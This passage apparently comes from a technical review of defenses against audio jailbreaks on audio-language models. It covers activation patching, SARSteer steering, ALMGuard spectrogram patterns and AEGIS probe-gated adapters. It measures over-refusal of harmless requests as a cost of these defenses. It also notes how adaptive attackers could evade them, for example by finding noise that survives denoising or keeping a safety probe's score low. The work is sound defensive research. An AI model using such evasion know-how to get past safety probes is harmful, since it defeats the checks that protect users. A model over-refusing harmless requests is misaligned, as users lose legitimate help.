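ΔA = (1/L) · Σ |A(xₙ + δₙ) − A(xₙ)|, summed from n = 1 to L,

where L is the number of positions in the input, A is the neuron's activation, xₙ is the clean input at position n, and δₙ is the change that the noise makes there. They ranked the neurons by ΔA and selected the top few percent.

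Their best method, activation patching, overwrites these neurons' activations with the values from a clean recording. If noise has pushed an activation from 0.2 to 1.4, the defense sets it back to 0.2. A real service doesn't have a clean version of an attacker's recording, so it would run a noise-removal program on the recording and use the activations from the result. The defense needs extra passes through the model, so it takes about three times as much computing as an ordinary reply, not counting the noise removal.

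Without a defense, Qwen2-Audio avoided a harmful answer on 20.5% of the attacked recordings. Patching raised this to as much as 99%, and the noise-removal program alone raised it to 99.2%. But patching does less damage to ordinary use, as the next table shows. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of words the model got wrong when transcribing clear and more difficult speech. The last column gives a score out of 10 for its answers to questions about speech, music and other sounds.

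| Defense | Errors, clear speech | Errors, difficult speech | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 5.3 | 6.77 |
| Noise removal alone | 3.4 | 6.8 | 6.28 |
| Random noise, weakest setting | 7.3 | 21.3 | 5.96 |
| Patching 10% of neurons in the audio encoder | 2.9 | 6.3 | 6.41 |
| Patching 5% of neurons in the language model | 3.2 | 5.9 | 6.80 |

Adding random noise, the audio counterpart of SmoothLLM's character changes, did more damage than patching even at the weakest noise setting. At the strongest setting, the model got 58% of the words wrong in difficult speech. Adding a constant to the sensitive neurons in the audio encoder made the model misrecognize 86% of the words in clear speech.

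The safety and ordinary-use results come from different versions of the defense. For the safety test, Djanibekov and colleagues copied activations from the original clean recordings, which a real defender wouldn't have. For the ordinary-use test, they used noise removal. The results therefore don't show how many attacks the noise-removal version would stop, although the success of noise removal alone is encouraging. They also judged safety by searching replies for certain phrases, a method that could count a meaningless reply as safe.

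The attacker had full access to the model but designed the noise against the undefended version. An attacker who knew about the defense could search for noise that survives the removal program. It is also unclear how patching could stop a role-play, since restoring the clean recording's activations restores the role-play too.

The noise-removal result may be the most useful one for a customer without access to activations, because the customer can clean a recording before sending it to any hosted model. In this test, removing noise stopped almost all the noise attacks and lowered the quality of Qwen2-Audio's answers by half a point out of 10.

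### SARSteer: adding a refusal direction

Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it writes. Lin and colleagues first tried two steering methods developed for text. In both, the vector is the difference between the average activations for two groups of spoken requests. One vector pointed from harmful requests to harmless ones, and the other from harmful requests the model had answered to those it had refused.

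Both vectors made Qwen2-Audio less safe. The attack success rate on 250 harmful spoken requests rose from 51.6% to 84.0% with the first vector and to 90.8% with the second. Lin and colleagues explain this with plots of the activations, in which typed harmful and harmless requests start out mixed together and separate in the middle layers, while spoken ones are already separate in the early layers and remain so. They conclude that spoken requests have no shared region across which a vector could steer the model. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so this evidence is only suggestive.

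The first vector may have failed for the simpler reason that moving a harmful request's activations toward those of harmless requests could make the model treat the request as harmless. JBShield does the reverse, strengthening the toxic signal to cause a refusal. That reason can't apply to the second vector, which pointed toward refusals and still made Qwen2-Audio less safe.

SARSteer gets its vector from text instead.

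1. Give the model 100 harmful recordings, each with a typed instruction to answer the question in the audio, and record the activations.
2. Do the same with the sentence "I cannot assist with that" added to the typed instruction.
3. Subtract the first average from the second. The recordings are the same in both, so the difference v reflects only the added refusal.
4. Give the model 100 harmless recordings and find the ten directions in which their activations vary most.
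5. Remove the part of v that lies along those directions, so that steering affects harmless requests less.

If the columns of U are the ten directions from step 4, the final vector is

v′ = v − UUᵀv,

and the defense adds 0.1 · v′ to the activations at each layer while the model replies. In an example with two dimensions, suppose v = (3, 4) and the activations for harmless requests vary only along the first axis. Then v′ = (0, 4), and the defense adds (0, 0.4).

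To measure refusals of harmless requests, Lin and colleagues paired each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one, such as a question about forging a bank statement with one about obtaining an official statement. Their balanced score averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered. The table shows percentages and includes AdaShield's instruction, adapted from images to audio, for comparison.

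| Model | Defense | Attack success, harmful requests read aloud | Attack success, audio jailbreaks | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | None | 51.6 | 48.8 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | AdaShield | 30.0 | 19.0 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | SARSteer | 10.8 | 18.0 | 80.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | None | 15.6 | 17.0 | 61.4 |
| Kimi-Audio | AdaShield | 0.0 | 1.5 | 52.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | SARSteer | 10.0 | 11.0 | 88.8 |

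SARSteer had the highest balanced score on both models, though AdaShield stopped more attacks on Kimi-Audio. A defense can still score 80 while refusing up to 40% of harmless requests, or 88.8 while refusing up to about 22%.

SARSteer barely changed scores on AIR-Bench, a test of ordinary questions about speech, music and other sounds. The average score rose from 7.43 to 7.53 out of 10 on Qwen2-Audio and fell from 7.20 to 7.10 on Kimi-Audio. But AIR-Bench isn't a sensitive test of excessive refusal. AdaShield raised Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate from 21.6% to 36.0% on harmless requests worded like harmful ones, and only from 1.2% to 2.8% on AIR-Bench questions. The refusal rates for harmless requests in the ten-model comparison may likewise be higher than ordinary users would experience, if those requests resemble the harmful ones.

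Lin and colleagues report that SARSteer also withstood optimized noise and spoken versions of PAIR and GCG. They calculated each model's vector from one set of requests and used it on all the others, which suggests that the vector captures something more general than the topics in that set.

### ALMGuard: a protective pattern in the sound

Many audio-language models first convert a recording into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that give the strength of the sound in each frequency band at each moment. ALMGuard adds the same pattern to the spectrogram of every request. This pattern makes a refusal more likely, which is the opposite of what adversarial noise does in a jailbreak.

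To find the pattern δ, Jin and colleagues took recordings of known jailbreaks and minimized

L = −Σ log p(yⱼ | M + m ⊙ δ, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁),

where M is the spectrogram, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of a fixed refusal, and m is a mask that is 1 for selected frequency bands and 0 for the rest. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, so the pattern changes only the selected bands. A further limit keeps every change small.

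The mask is there to protect ordinary speech. For each band, they computed

s = g_safe / (g_speech + ε),

where g_safe measures how strongly changes in that band affect the refusal loss, g_speech measures how strongly they affect speech recognition, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They kept the bands with the highest s. Suppose one band has g_safe = 0.6 and g_speech = 0.2, while another has 0.8 for both. The first scores about 3 and the second about 1, so ALMGuard prefers the first even though the second has more influence on refusals.

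On Qwen2-Audio, ALMGuard reduced the success rates of two recent audio attacks to 3.1% and 0.5%. Across four models, it reduced the average success rate of the audio attacks to 4.6%. Jin and colleagues report no noticeable loss on two tests of ordinary tasks and strong robustness to adaptive attacks. The defense requires almost no extra computation to run because it adds the same numbers to every spectrogram.

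They also offer a theoretical argument that the protection extends to new attacks. For a fixed pattern and n training examples, the average loss on new examples exceeds the average training loss by at most

√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − α, if the loss lies between 0 and 1. With 500 examples and α = 0.05, the margin is about 0.06.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks. It requires the pattern to be chosen before anyone sees the training examples, but ALMGuard fits its pattern to them. It also assumes that new attacks come from the same distribution as the old ones, whereas an attacker who knows about the defense will try to find a different kind. The experiments on unseen and adaptive attacks are better evidence of how well the defense works.

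ALMGuard adds a pattern to the spectrogram, which the provider computes, so a customer can't apply the defense by uploading recordings. Jin and colleagues also tried adding a pattern to the sound wave itself, which a customer could do, but this harmed the model's ordinary performance more. Someone with access to the model's gradients would still have to create the pattern.

### Intervening only when the model detects a risk

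SARSteer and ALMGuard act on every request, including harmless ones. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) intervene only when a probe in the middle layers detects a risk. They found that these layers still contain information about a request's harmfulness when a jailbreak succeeds, which fits OMNIGUARD's 93% accuracy on speech. The later layers seem to fail to turn that information into a refusal.

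When AEGIS's probe detects a risk, it switches on safety adapters, small components added to the later layers that make a refusal more likely. This lowered the average rate of unsafe replies from 17.9% to 0.4% across six audio-language models and three sets of audio jailbreaks, with only a marginal increase in refusals of harmless requests. However, the adapters never switch on if an attacker with the model's weights can keep the probe's score low, as Derya and Sunar did with JBShield.
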